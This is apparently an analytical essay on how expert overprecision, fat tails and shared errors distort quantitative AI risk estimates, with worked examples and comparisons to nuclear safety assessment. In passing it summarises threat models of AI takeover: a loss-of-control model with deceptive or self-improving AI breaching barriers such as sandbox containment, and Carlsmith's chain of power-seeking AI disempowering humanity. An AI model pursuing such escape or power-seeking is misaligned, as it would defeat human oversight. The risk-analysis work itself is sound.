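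This omission does not affect expected damage, because an average already includes the rare large losses. It does affect exceedance probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest their method could support a claim of 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1bn, and a distribution of averages is the right basis for that claim. They also suggest claims about the probability that annual damage itself will exceed some amount, but those claims also require the variation between events. Assessing the chance of crossing SB 53's $1bn threshold requires it too, because the threshold applies to a single incident.

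The gap matters most when successful attacks are rare, as in the invented model, where one attack a year leaves no other losses to offset an unusually large or small one. With 10,000 attacks a year in the example above, large and small losses would mostly offset each other, and total damage would usually be within about 15% of its expected value.

Fat tails can also bias an expert's estimate of the average. Someone who has studied twenty attacks from this distribution has a 73% chance of having seen none that cost more than $100m. In that case, those attacks would cost about $5.7m each on average, below the true average of $10m. If she relied on that experience, her best guess would be too low, and a narrow range around it would make the error worse.

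A two-level Monte Carlo simulation is a standard way to include both kinds of uncertainty. The computer first draws a possible value for the average, then draws individual attacks that vary around it. Murray and colleagues mention this method but leave it out of their first models to keep them simple. The method would also require an estimate of how much attacks differ from one another, which experts would probably have to provide too.

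## How narrow inputs shrink the tail of the result

The invented example multiplies four independent lognormal inputs. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, calls such models ubiquitous in risk assessment and gives formulae for solving them with a desk calculator instead of simulation. The same formulae show how much the tail shrinks when every input range is too narrow.

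### The arithmetic of a product

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each input's logarithm follows a bell curve, and adding independent bell curves gives another bell curve. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the separate variances:

s² = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²

Here s₁ to s₄ are the standard deviations of the inputs' logarithms, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage. The other results follow from s and the medians:

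- median damage = the product of the four medians
- mean damage = median × exp(s²/2)
- chance that damage exceeds T = 1 − Φ(ln(T/median)/s)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The mean is higher than the median because high results raise the mean more than low results lower it. A result ten times the median is above the median by nine times its value, while a result one tenth of the median is below it by only 0.9 times its value.

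Each input in the example has a log standard deviation of 0.668, so s is 0.668 × √4, or 1.336. Mean damage is $10m × exp(0.892), or $24m. The $1bn threshold is 100 times the $10m median, and ln(100) is 4.605, or 3.45 standard deviations. The chance of damage reaching $1bn is therefore 0.028%, or about one in 3,500.

The formula closely matches a published simulation. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) multiplied two independent lognormal inputs with medians of 2 and 5 and log standard deviations of about 0.1 and 0.2. The product exceeded 14 in 6.5% of draws, and the formula gives 6.6%.

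The 95th percentile of damage in the example is $90m, nine times the median. Setting all four inputs to the tops of their ranges gives $810m, but the chance of damage above that is only about one in 2,000, because independent inputs rarely come out high together. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, works directly with the ratio between two percentiles. In the example, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th is 9 for each input and 81 for damage. Multiplying the four input ratios would give 6,561.

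### From a hit rate to the spread the analyst should use

All of this takes the experts at their word. An analyst who knows their hit rate can work out how wide the distributions should have been. On a bell curve, the central 90% lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. If an expert's "90%" ranges really contain the truth a share h of the time, their ends are only z standard deviations from the middle, where z bounds the central share h. So

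true spread = stated spread × 1.645/z.

For a hit rate of 70%, z is 1.036 and the spread grows by a factor of 1.59. For 50%, z is 0.674 and the factor is 2.44. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so the factor multiplies the logarithmic distance from the median. At a 50% hit rate, a range from a third of the median to three times the median widens to about a fifteenth to fifteen times the median.

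| Hit rate of the "90%" ranges | Range each input should have had | s | Mean damage | 95th percentile | Chance above $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | median ÷ 3 to × 3 | 1.34 | $24m | $90m | 0.028% |
| 70% | median ÷ 5.7 to × 5.7 | 2.12 | $95m | $330m | 1.5% |
| 50% | median ÷ 15 to × 15 | 3.26 | $2.0bn | $2.1bn | 7.9% |

Median damage is $10m in every row. An analyst who trusts the experts' ranges reports the figures in the first row. If half of those ranges miss the true value, the chance of damage above $1bn is about 280 times the reported chance, and mean damage is more than 80 times the reported mean.

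McKenzie and colleagues estimated that typical hit rates are 30% to 60%, so the bottom row is not an extreme case. In *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring give NASA engineers a rule of thumb that implies a hit rate of 50%: experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events.

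Careful elicitation still leaves a large error. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found a 68.1% hit rate for 80% ranges, which means the ranges need to be about 1.29 times as wide. Applying this correction to the example raises the chance of exceeding $1bn to 0.37%, or 13 times the reported figure.

### Why distant thresholds suffer most

The median does not change, because multiplying the top of a range and dividing the bottom by the same factor leaves its middle on a ratio scale unchanged. Widening does reduce the number of standard deviations between the median and the threshold. For a $1bn threshold, the distance is 3.45 standard deviations at the stated widths and 1.41 at the widths implied by a 50% hit rate. The tail of a bell curve falls proportionally faster the further out one goes. The chance of exceeding two standard deviations is about a seventh of the chance of exceeding one, but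 the chance of exceeding five is less than a hundredth of the chance of exceeding four. The same widening therefore raises the chance of exceeding a remote threshold by a much larger factor than the chance of exceeding a near one.

| Threshold | Ranges right 90% of the time | Right 70% | Right 50% | Last column ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 96% | 86% | 76% | 0.8 |
| $10m | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
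| $100m | 4.2% | 14% | 24% | 6 |
| $1bn | 0.028% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 280 |
| $10bn | 0.000012% | 0.056% | 1.7% | about 150,000 |

Narrow ranges understate the chance of very low damage as well as very high damage. Below the median, they therefore overstate the chance that damage will exceed a given amount. With overconfident experts, the estimated chance that damage will exceed $1m is 96%, when the correct figure at a 50% hit rate is 76%.

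This affects the claims that Murray and colleagues propose, which state with 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds a certain amount, because that amount is always below the median. In the example, the analyst could claim 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds $1.8m using the stated ranges, but only about $150,000 using ranges widened for a 50% hit rate. Overconfident experts would therefore make a company's evidence look too strong, whether it is evidence that a risk is large or that it is small.

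The mean is less reliable than the exceedance probabilities because it depends heavily on the most extreme outcomes. In the 50% case, 97% of expected damage comes from the 7.9% of outcomes above $1bn. Almost two fifths comes from outcomes above $1tn a year, which are not credible because $1tn is twice Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's central estimate for all cybercrime worldwide. Capping damage at $500bn would cut the mean from $2.0bn to about $1.3bn and leave the 7.9% probability of exceeding $1bn unchanged.

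### If the medians are wrong

The table assumes that the medians are correct and that the experts' only error is giving ranges that are too narrow. If instead the ranges had the right width but every median were half what it should be, the four errors would multiply. The correct median damage would then be $160m, and the chance of exceeding $1bn would be 8.5%, slightly worse than in the bottom row of the table. These experts would have a hit rate of about 72%, and an analyst who attributed all their misses to narrow ranges would estimate that chance at a little below 1.5%. If every median were twice what it should be, the chance would be about one in 60 million.

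Errors that overestimate some inputs and underestimate others act like extra spread, and the hit rate already reflects them. A bias in the same direction across inputs is more dangerous because widening the input ranges does not remove it.

We have good reason to doubt experts' medians. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared 10,189 expert forecasts from 40 panels with the true values. The average percentage error never stabilized as he added forecasts, because ever larger errors kept appearing. This is partly due to his measure, which caps the error at 100% when a positive forecast is too low but has no cap when it is too high. The result still suggests that a median can be wrong by far more than a factor of two.

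Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, estimated errors in the location and width of experts' ranges together, using seven experts' answers about objects launched into orbit over 26 years. For a new expert from the same population, their model's central estimates were that the median should be lowered by about a fifth, the distance from the median to the lower end of the range multiplied by 1.8, and the distance to the upper end multiplied by about five. If that pattern holds elsewhere, widening both sides equally gives the upper tail too little probability. But seven people's answers to 26 versions of one question are weak evidence for a general rule.

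How much widening an input raises its 95th percentile also depends on whether the modeler holds the median or the mean fixed. Britton and colleagues take a part with an estimated 50 failures per million hours and raise its error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, from 3 to 9. The 95th percentile rises from 150 to 450 if 50 is the median, but only from 120 to 184 if 50 is the mean, because the curve has to shift left to keep the mean in place. They report that fixing the mean is the usual practice in aerospace, often without a strong rationale, and recommend fixing the median.

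The choice makes a big difference in the invented example. With the mean held at $24m and the ranges widened to match a 50% hit rate, median damage falls to about $120,000 and the chance of exceeding $1bn is 0.28% instead of 7.9%. Even 0.28% is ten times the reported figure. The right answer depends on whether the experts' best guesses were medians or means.

### If the experts are not all equally overconfident

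*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 of the 90% ranges in Cooke's collection and found significant differences between studies, experts and questions. Assuming the same hit rate for every input is therefore a simplification, and it tends to understate risk. If two of the four inputs have ranges that are right 90% of the time and the other two 50% of the time, the average hit rate is 70%, but the chance of exceeding $1bn is 3.2%, about double the table's figure for 70%. The widest inputs contribute most to the result's spread because the formula squares each input's spread before adding them.

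Not knowing the hit rate has a similar effect. An analyst who thinks the whole panel is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time should average the corresponding results, 0.028% and 7.9%, which gives 4.0%.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, treat the ratio of true to stated spread as uncertain in the same way, which produces a curve with much heavier tails than a bell curve. With the setting that fitted old projections of population and energy use, the chance of a value more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast is almost 50%, compared with 5% for a bell curve. Their model assumes that forecasts are never underconfident, which makes the tails somewhat heavier.

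Taleb and Cirillo (2019) point out in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* that an estimate of error is itself an estimate, with its own error, and so on. In one case, the standard deviation might be 20% too high or too low, and each further layer of error is nine tenths the size of the one before. The variance rises by only 23%, but the fourth moment, which depends mostly on extreme values, more than triples. An analyst has to stop adding layers somewhere, and Taleb and Cirillo ask only that the analyst present the stopping point as a judgment.

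### If the inputs are not lognormal

UT Austin's teaching slides *Lognormal Distribution* explain that the product of many independent quantities tends towards a lognormal under fairly broad conditions, whatever the shape of each quantity's distribution. This gives some support to the lognormal shape here, but four inputs are not many, and the approximation is less accurate in the tail than in the middle of the distribution.

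Evidence from science suggests that real errors have heavier tails. *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If scientists' stated uncertainties were right and their errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard uncertainties about once in 1.8 million comparisons. The actual rate was 2% in medicine and 12% in comparisons between laboratories. A Student t-distribution with two or three degrees of freedom fitted the differences reasonably well. These measurements relied on instruments and data, so it would be surprising if errors in judgments about future cyberattacks had thinner tails.

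If all four logarithms have a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the stated 90% ranges stay the same, the chance of exceeding $1bn rises more than twentyfold, from 0.028% to about 0.7%. This happens even though the experts in this version are perfectly calibrated at 90%.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes a more direct way to thicken a tail. The modeller keeps the fitted distribution for most draws but, with a small probability, draws from a separate heavy-tailed distribution of extreme failures. In the invented example, a 1% chance of an extreme failure, with a 50% chance that it causes more than $1bn in damage, would add 0.5 percentage points, far more than the original 0.028%. This method still depends on someone's judgment of how likely an extreme failure is, here 1%.

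The formula also works only when success probabilities are far below 1. Even the widest version in the table puts only about one draw in 90,000 above 100% when the median is 0.001, but the same widening would put 23% of draws above 100% if the median were 0.3. Long chains of more likely steps therefore need a different method, and so do inputs that depend on one another.

### A model with a very narrow result

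*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) puts the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%. It uses a bow-tie diagram, with a fault tree leading to the central accident on the left and an event tree leading away from it on the right. The left side has six threats, such as deceptive or self-improving AI, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the probabilities that its barriers fail, then adds up the six results.

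In the self-improvement path, for example, the threat has a probability of 15%, and its three barriers fail 60%, 40% and 45% of the time, so the path contributes 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 1.6%. Every input has a triangular distribution. The failure rate of the first barrier, keeping the AI in a sealed environment, ranges from 50% to 70%, and the model gives zero probability to values outside that range. The paper reports finding no direct source for this range, which was inferred partly from informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it.

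The range of results is so narrow because the input ranges are narrow and because the simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, so high values for some nearly always offset low values for others. The result would be 4% if every input were at its lower limit and 30% if every input were at its upper limit.

The range from 11.3% to 14.4% therefore measures how much the answer moves when these inputs vary independently within these limits, not how far the answer might be from a well-informed estimate. The paper cites a survey in which experts' estimates for a similar event ranged from 10% to 80%. It presents its own narrow range as a sign of consistency and robustness, but adds that this holds under the given assumptions and that barriers failing together could raise the risk.

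Widening the inputs would not close the gap. Multiplying every input's spread by 2.44, the correction for a 50% hit rate, would stretch the result to roughly 9% to 18%. The effect is much smaller than in the invented example because these ranges are narrower in ratio terms and because adding six paths averages out some of the error. The central figure would hardly move, since the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means, and widening an input evenly on both sides doesn't change its mean. Overprecision therefore mostly affects how much confidence a reader has in the 12.8% figure, while the figure itself depends mainly on where the inputs are centred, the list of threats and the assumption of independence.

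The range of the paper's severity score is too narrow for its stated method. The score includes the probability of losing control as a factor, and that probability varies by about 12% either way. Since variances add, the score should vary by at least as much, but its 90% range of 1.75 to 1.96 is only about 6% either way. The simulation may have held the probability fixed when it calculated severity.

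Running the simulation more times would not fix any of this. The paper used 1,000 runs for its main result. A million would estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles more precisely, but they would still be percentiles of the same assumed distributions. Extra runs are useful in the invented example, where 1,000 runs would have a 75% chance of producing no result above $1bn. A million runs would produce about 280 such results and put the chance of exceeding $1bn at 0.028%, give or take about a tenth of that figure. But if the experts' hit rate is really 50%, that estimate is still 280 times too low.

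Ferson shows how a simulation can produce more confidence than its inputs justify. Suppose an analyst knows only that one quantity lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.3 and 0.5. The analyst can conclude only that their product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. If the analyst makes every value in each range equally likely and draws the two independently, the simulation gives only a 2.6% chance that the product exceeds 0.18. That low probability comes entirely from the assumptions of equal likelihood and independence. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick did, could accept both assumptions as honest guesses, but would have to defend them as such.

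The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 drew the same criticism. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a review group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that their error bounds were in general greatly understated. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites an analysis for the Electric Power Research Institute that found the bounds perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the institute's reviews with the review group's and estimates that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and its mean too high by a factor of 12, so the study was probably both too confident and too pessimistic about reactors.

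## Chains of probabilities, and errors that the steps share

Many AI catastrophe models multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps. Ranges that are too narrow distort the average less in such a chain, as long as the errors in different steps are unrelated. If all the steps share the same error, the average can be several times too low.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considered are highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

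| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1tn of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
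| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. He had always called them unstable. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

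Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even when the steps depend on one another, because the chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. But the person making the estimates has to judge each step as if the earlier ones had happened. Carlsmith warns that people may find this hard and so treat the steps as less related than they are.

Carlsmith also warns that the final probability may depend on the number of steps. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step will give a ten-step argument at most a 35% chance and a twenty-step argument at most 12%. As a check, he rewrote his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this check was worth much, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

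### When narrow ranges leave the average alone

Suppose an analyst thinks a step has a 90% chance of happening if some technical problem is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy, and she considers the two cases equally likely. Her probability for the step is the mean, 60%.

Now take two uncertain steps. The first has probability xᵢ with chance pᵢ, and the second has probability yⱼ with chance qⱼ. If her errors on the two steps are independent, the chance of any particular pair of values is pᵢqⱼ, and

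mean of the product = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼxᵢyⱼ = (Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ) × (Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ) = product of the means.

The same argument works for any number of steps. The result does not depend on the widths of the ranges, so ranges that are too narrow but have the right means still give the right average risk. In the invented example, by contrast, widening the ranges raised mean damage because the medians stayed fixed.

A chain of six such steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.3 or 0.9, has 64 equally likely combinations. The mean risk is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, but 42 of the 64 combinations give a risk of 2.0% or less. In seven other combinations, at least five steps take the high value and the risk exceeds 10%. Those seven account for more than half of the mean.

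An overprecise analyst might instead give each step a probability of 0.5 or 0.7. The table compares her chain with the correct one, first with independent errors and then with a single shared error that makes all six probabilities too high or all six too low.

| | Too narrow: 0.5 or 0.7 | Correct: 0.3 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk, independent errors | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Chance that the risk is above 10%, independent errors | 1.6% | 10.9% |
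| Mean risk, one shared error | 6.7% | 26.6% |

If the errors in the steps' probabilities are independent, the analyst gets the average risk right but misses most of the chance that the risk is high. If the steps share an error, her average is also wrong, by a factor of four. Each step's probability is still 60% on average, but the overall risk is either 0.07% or 53%, and the mean of those two is 26.6%.

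Perfect conditional estimates would give the same figure without a simulation. The first step has a probability of 60%. If it happens, the world is more likely to be one where every step is likely, so the second step should get 75%, the third 84%, and the remaining three 88%, 89% and 90%. Their product is 26.6%. Someone who answers 60% every time, because each step looks no different from the last, gets 4.7%. Carlsmith warned about this mistake, and a reader cannot tell from the six numbers alone whether someone has made it.

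### A survey-based estimate of 1.6%

An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk, run by the philanthropic Future Fund, argued that analysts had overestimated the risk by ignoring uncertainty. He asked 42 readers of blogs and forums about AI and effective altruism to give probabilities for the steps in a modified version of Carlsmith's chain. His version assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence, had no 2070 deadline, and left out cases where people deliberately use the AI to destroy humanity.

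His method came from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which asks why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. A single run could therefore combine an optimistic figure for one factor with someone else's pessimistic figure for the next.

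The contest entrant did the same with his respondents' answers. He got 18.7% when he multiplied the average answers for the six steps. He then drew 5,000 random combinations of answers and got a headline figure of 1.6%. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

Respondents who did not call themselves experts thought people were about equally likely to stop a power-seeking AI or fail to. The 14 self-described experts put the chance of failure at about three in four. Disagreement about this step, containment, accounted for almost the whole difference between the two groups' totals. Among scenarios where an AI is out of control, containment was also the step that best separated the low-risk simulated worlds from the high-risk ones, and the entrant recommended more research on it.

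### Which average to use

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds from the 5,000 combinations, converted back to a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities from the same combinations was 9.7%, about six times as high.

Critics argued that bets and expected losses require the arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a gamble has a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance is 25%, so a ticket that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so the same ticket would appear to lose $11 on average. A company calculating expected harm would make the same mistake if it multiplied the harm by 1.6% instead of 9.7%.

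The geometric mean also barely changes when the steps share errors. In the six-step chain of 0.3s and 0.9s, it is 2.0% when the errors are independent and 2.8% when all six steps move together, even though the chance of catastrophe rises from 4.7% to 26.6%.

The entrant replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that any single average distracts from the distribution. Others defended the geometric mean as a way to combine forecasts, citing evidence that it has beaten the arithmetic mean when many people forecast the same event. If one of ten forecasters is certain of disaster, the arithmetic mean is at least 10%, whatever the others think. These are reasonable points about pooling people's opinions, but the 5,000 combinations in the simulation are possible states of the world. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore the arithmetic mean of the chances in each.

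That mean can be calculated without the simulation. The entrant drew each step independently, so the simulated mean had to approach the product of the steps' arithmetic means, which he calculated as 9.74% when a commenter asked. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore doesn't measure the effect of uncertainty. He used geometric means of odds for both figures, which raised the step averages because many answers were close to 100%, and lowered the average of the products because many products were close to zero.

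Uncertainty does matter in the problem Sandberg and colleagues designed the method for. In a simplified version of their model, nine factors each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and their product is the chance that a star has an intelligent civilisation. Setting every factor to its mean of 0.1 gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star. That means an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If the factors vary independently, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, but the expected number of civilisations is still 100 because a few cases with very large numbers keep the average up.

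"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimated the chance of finding no civilisations, which depends heavily on how widely the possible values spread. The contest asked for the probability of one catastrophe, which is already the mean of the possible probabilities. So the method can resolve the Fermi paradox without lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The spread is still useful to someone who can find out more before acting. If a house has a 10% yearly risk of fire because a dangerous electrician may have wired it, the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to buy expensive insurance. The entrant's argument for studying containment follows the same reasoning, and it still holds despite the criticism of his headline figure.

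### Answers that belong together

Drawing each step's probability separately also mixes different people's views. Suppose Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each a 99% chance. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If an analyst picks one of their answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, and almost every simulated world combines their opposing views. That would make sense only if their disagreements at each step were unrelated, but they seem more likely to reflect a general difference in optimism about AI.

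When the entrant kept each person's six answers together and multiplied them, the arithmetic mean of the totals was 17.3%, compared with 9.7% when he mixed answers across people. (A few missing answers make the comparison slightly inexact.) He acknowledged that correlated answers were the biggest limitation of his method, but pointed out that few pairs of steps had clear correlations, and that most of those involved the difficulty of making AI safe. He also thought an error of a factor of two was tolerable when people's estimates differed by factors of ten. That is fair for his claim about low-risk worlds, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the mean. Weak correlations between many pairs of steps can also add up.

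The result was also sensitive to extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. He had already changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because the method does not work with either value.

One critic also objected that the survey did not capture how unsure each person was. Two respondents might both answer 50%, one because she thinks a step is a coin toss and the other because she thinks it is either nearly certain or nearly impossible. The survey asked for single numbers, so it treated these two respondents identically, and some respondents complained that they could not enter a view with two peaks. If all 42 respondents had given the same six answers, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty, however unsure each of them felt. The spread of the simulated worlds therefore can't show whether anyone's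 ranges were too narrow.

### Routes that a chain leaves out

A chain describes one way to reach catastrophe, and others may exist, so Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong commercial or military incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

The contest entrant conceded that the structure of his model was uncertain too. The model covered only one AI system, although containing that system would not ensure that later ones were contained. If each of ten systems independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

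Shared errors lower the average risk when any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas they raise it when every step in a chain has to happen. Suppose the 5% reflects a one in ten chance that containment methods are poor, in which case each system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise none does. The chance that at least one of the ten systems causes a catastrophe is then only 10%. A model that contains both kinds of structure, as most fault trees do, has to represent the shared error explicitly to get the right answer.

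### The same problem in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same type, and a serious accident requires both to fail. Engineers have estimated the pumps' failure probability *p* from one set of records, so if the estimate is too low for one pump it is too low for the other. If *p* has mean μ and variance σ², the chance that both fail is

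mean of p² = μ² + σ².

A simulation that draws the two pumps' probabilities separately gives only μ². If the mean and standard deviation are both 1%, the result is 1 in 10,000, but the correct answer is 2 in 10,000. Deng (2018) notes that when analysts leave out this correlation, using the mean of every input gives about the same result as sampling, as expected from the proof above.

Overprecision matters again because the formula includes the variance. If *p* has a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is three times its median, sharing the estimate makes the chance of a double failure 1.6 times μ². If the range was too narrow and needs the correction for a 50% hit rate, the chance is about 14 times μ², even with the mean of *p* held fixed. For three pumps, the chance that all fail is about 4 times μ³ with the original range and nearly 3,000 times μ³ with the corrected one. The last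 figure relies on a lognormal too wide to describe an actual probability, but widening the range clearly makes joint failure more likely.

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, set out the US nuclear regulator's approach to failure estimates that rely on the same data. Analysts group the components that share data, then draw one value per simulation run and use it for every component in the group. Without this step, both the mean risk and its uncertainty come out too low. Analysts may also discard combinations of failures as too unlikely to matter when including the correlation would have put them above the cut-off.

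Drouin and colleagues distinguish this correlation from common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as a flood, disables both pumps. The correlation comes from what the engineers don't know, so it would remain even if the pumps failed for unrelated reasons. A model needs to include both the correlation and common-cause failure.

The correction for nuclear plants is often small. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that the correction raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several plant models, but that it was significant for some accidents, such as several valves rupturing at once.

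EPRI also calculated how much of the total risk can come from pairs of related components before the correction reaches 10%. The share is about 18% if the 95th percentile of each failure rate is at most three times the median, but about 2% if it is ten times the median. For groups of three related components, the share is about 3% if the 95th percentile is at most three times the median.

AI risk models are likely to exceed these limits. Engineers can collect separate data on the many kinds of parts in a nuclear plant, but in a model of AI-aided attacks, the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate may all depend on how capable AI systems become. The forecasters' shared misses on AI benchmarks also suggest that AI risk models will exceed the limits.

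### Shared errors in the invented example

The invented example assumed that errors in its four inputs were unrelated. If every pair of log errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the logarithm of damage is no longer 4 × 0.668² but

s² = 0.668² × (4 + 12ρ).

The 12 comes from counting each of the six pairs of inputs twice. With a correlation of 0.5, s rises from 1.34 to 2.11 and mean damage rises from $24m to $93m. The chance of exceeding $1bn rises from 0.028% to 1.5%, about fifty times as high, even though no expert has widened a range. Independent errors have almost exactly the same effect when the experts' hit rate is 70%.

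| Correlation between log errors | Chance above $1bn, stated ranges | Chance above $1bn, ranges widened for a 50% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028% | 7.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.32% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 19% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 24% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 multiplies the reported chance by eleven. Correlation raises the chance by a smaller factor when the ranges are wide. An analyst who only widens the ranges or only accounts for correlation still gets too low an answer.

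Testing each expert's hit rate would not reveal shared errors. All four inputs could have perfectly calibrated 90% ranges, and the true values could still fall above all four ranges together far more often than they would if the errors were independent.

Errors can also offset one another. Suppose investigators have a good count of all attempted attacks but don't know how many people are behind them. If they overestimate the number of actors, they will underestimate the attempts per actor. A correlation of −0.5 between those two inputs, with the others independent, would lower the chance of exceeding $1bn from 0.028% to about 0.003%. It is best here to estimate the total number of attempts directly.

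### Ways to model shared errors

**A common parent variable** represents the cause of the shared error. In the invented example, the parent could be how capable AI systems turn out to be. The computer first draws a value for capability, then draws the four inputs, which all tend to be higher when capability is higher. If the parent accounts for half the variance of each input's logarithm, every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, and the overall chance of exceeding $1bn is 1.5%, as before.

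The parent also shows where the risk comes from. The chance of exceeding $1bn is about one in two million if capability is exactly what the experts expect, but 19% if it is two standard deviations higher. So a company that bases its estimate on these experts should watch for signs that AI is more capable than they assumed. But the experts have to estimate each input at several levels of capability, and if their range for capability is too narrow, that one mistake affects every input that depends on it.

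A **copula** is a formula that links inputs while leaving each one's distribution unchanged. With the most common kind, the Gaussian copula, the computer draws a set of correlated values from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding input's distribution. The inputs can therefore have different types of distribution, such as beta and lognormal. The analyst must supply a correlation for every pair of inputs, but doesn't have to explain why they move together. Four inputs require six correlations, and the 23 inputs in the loss-of-control model described earlier require 253.

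The choice of copula matters in the tail, much as the choice of distribution does for a single input. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one input is in its top 1%, the other has about a 13% chance of being in its top 1% too. Copulas based on distributions with fatter tails give a higher chance. Experts have rarely seen enough extreme cases to say which copula is right.

**Drawing from one expert at a time** doesn't require the analyst to specify correlations. For each run, the computer picks an expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions, which keeps optimists' inputs separate from pessimists'. In the contest survey, keeping each respondent's answers together raised the mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. This method takes the least work of the three when every expert has answered every question. But it captures only differences between experts. If all of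 them underestimate AI progress, as most forecasters did between 2022 and 2025, every run contains the same error. The method also treats each expert's own errors as independent unless the analyst links them some other way.

For AI risk models, a parent variable for capability seems the best choice, because the likely cause of the shared error is known and people can observe it as AI develops. The analyst can still sample one expert at a time and add the parent to each expert's distributions. A copula is better when inputs clearly move together but nobody can name a single cause.

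All three methods rely on judgment about how strongly errors are related, and there is little data to check it. That judgment is hard even for engineers who can test physical equipment. When the NRC began research on how similar components in a plant respond to the same earthquake, many specialists had long believed that their methods could be improved but had not agreed on how. One rule of thumb in that field sets the correlation at 1 for identical backup equipment and 0 for everything else. Analysts of AI risk could at least run their models at both extremes. In the invented example, that would replace a reported chance of 0.028% with a range from 0.028% to 4.2%, before any correction for the experts' overprecision.

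## Which inputs dominate the uncertainty of the result

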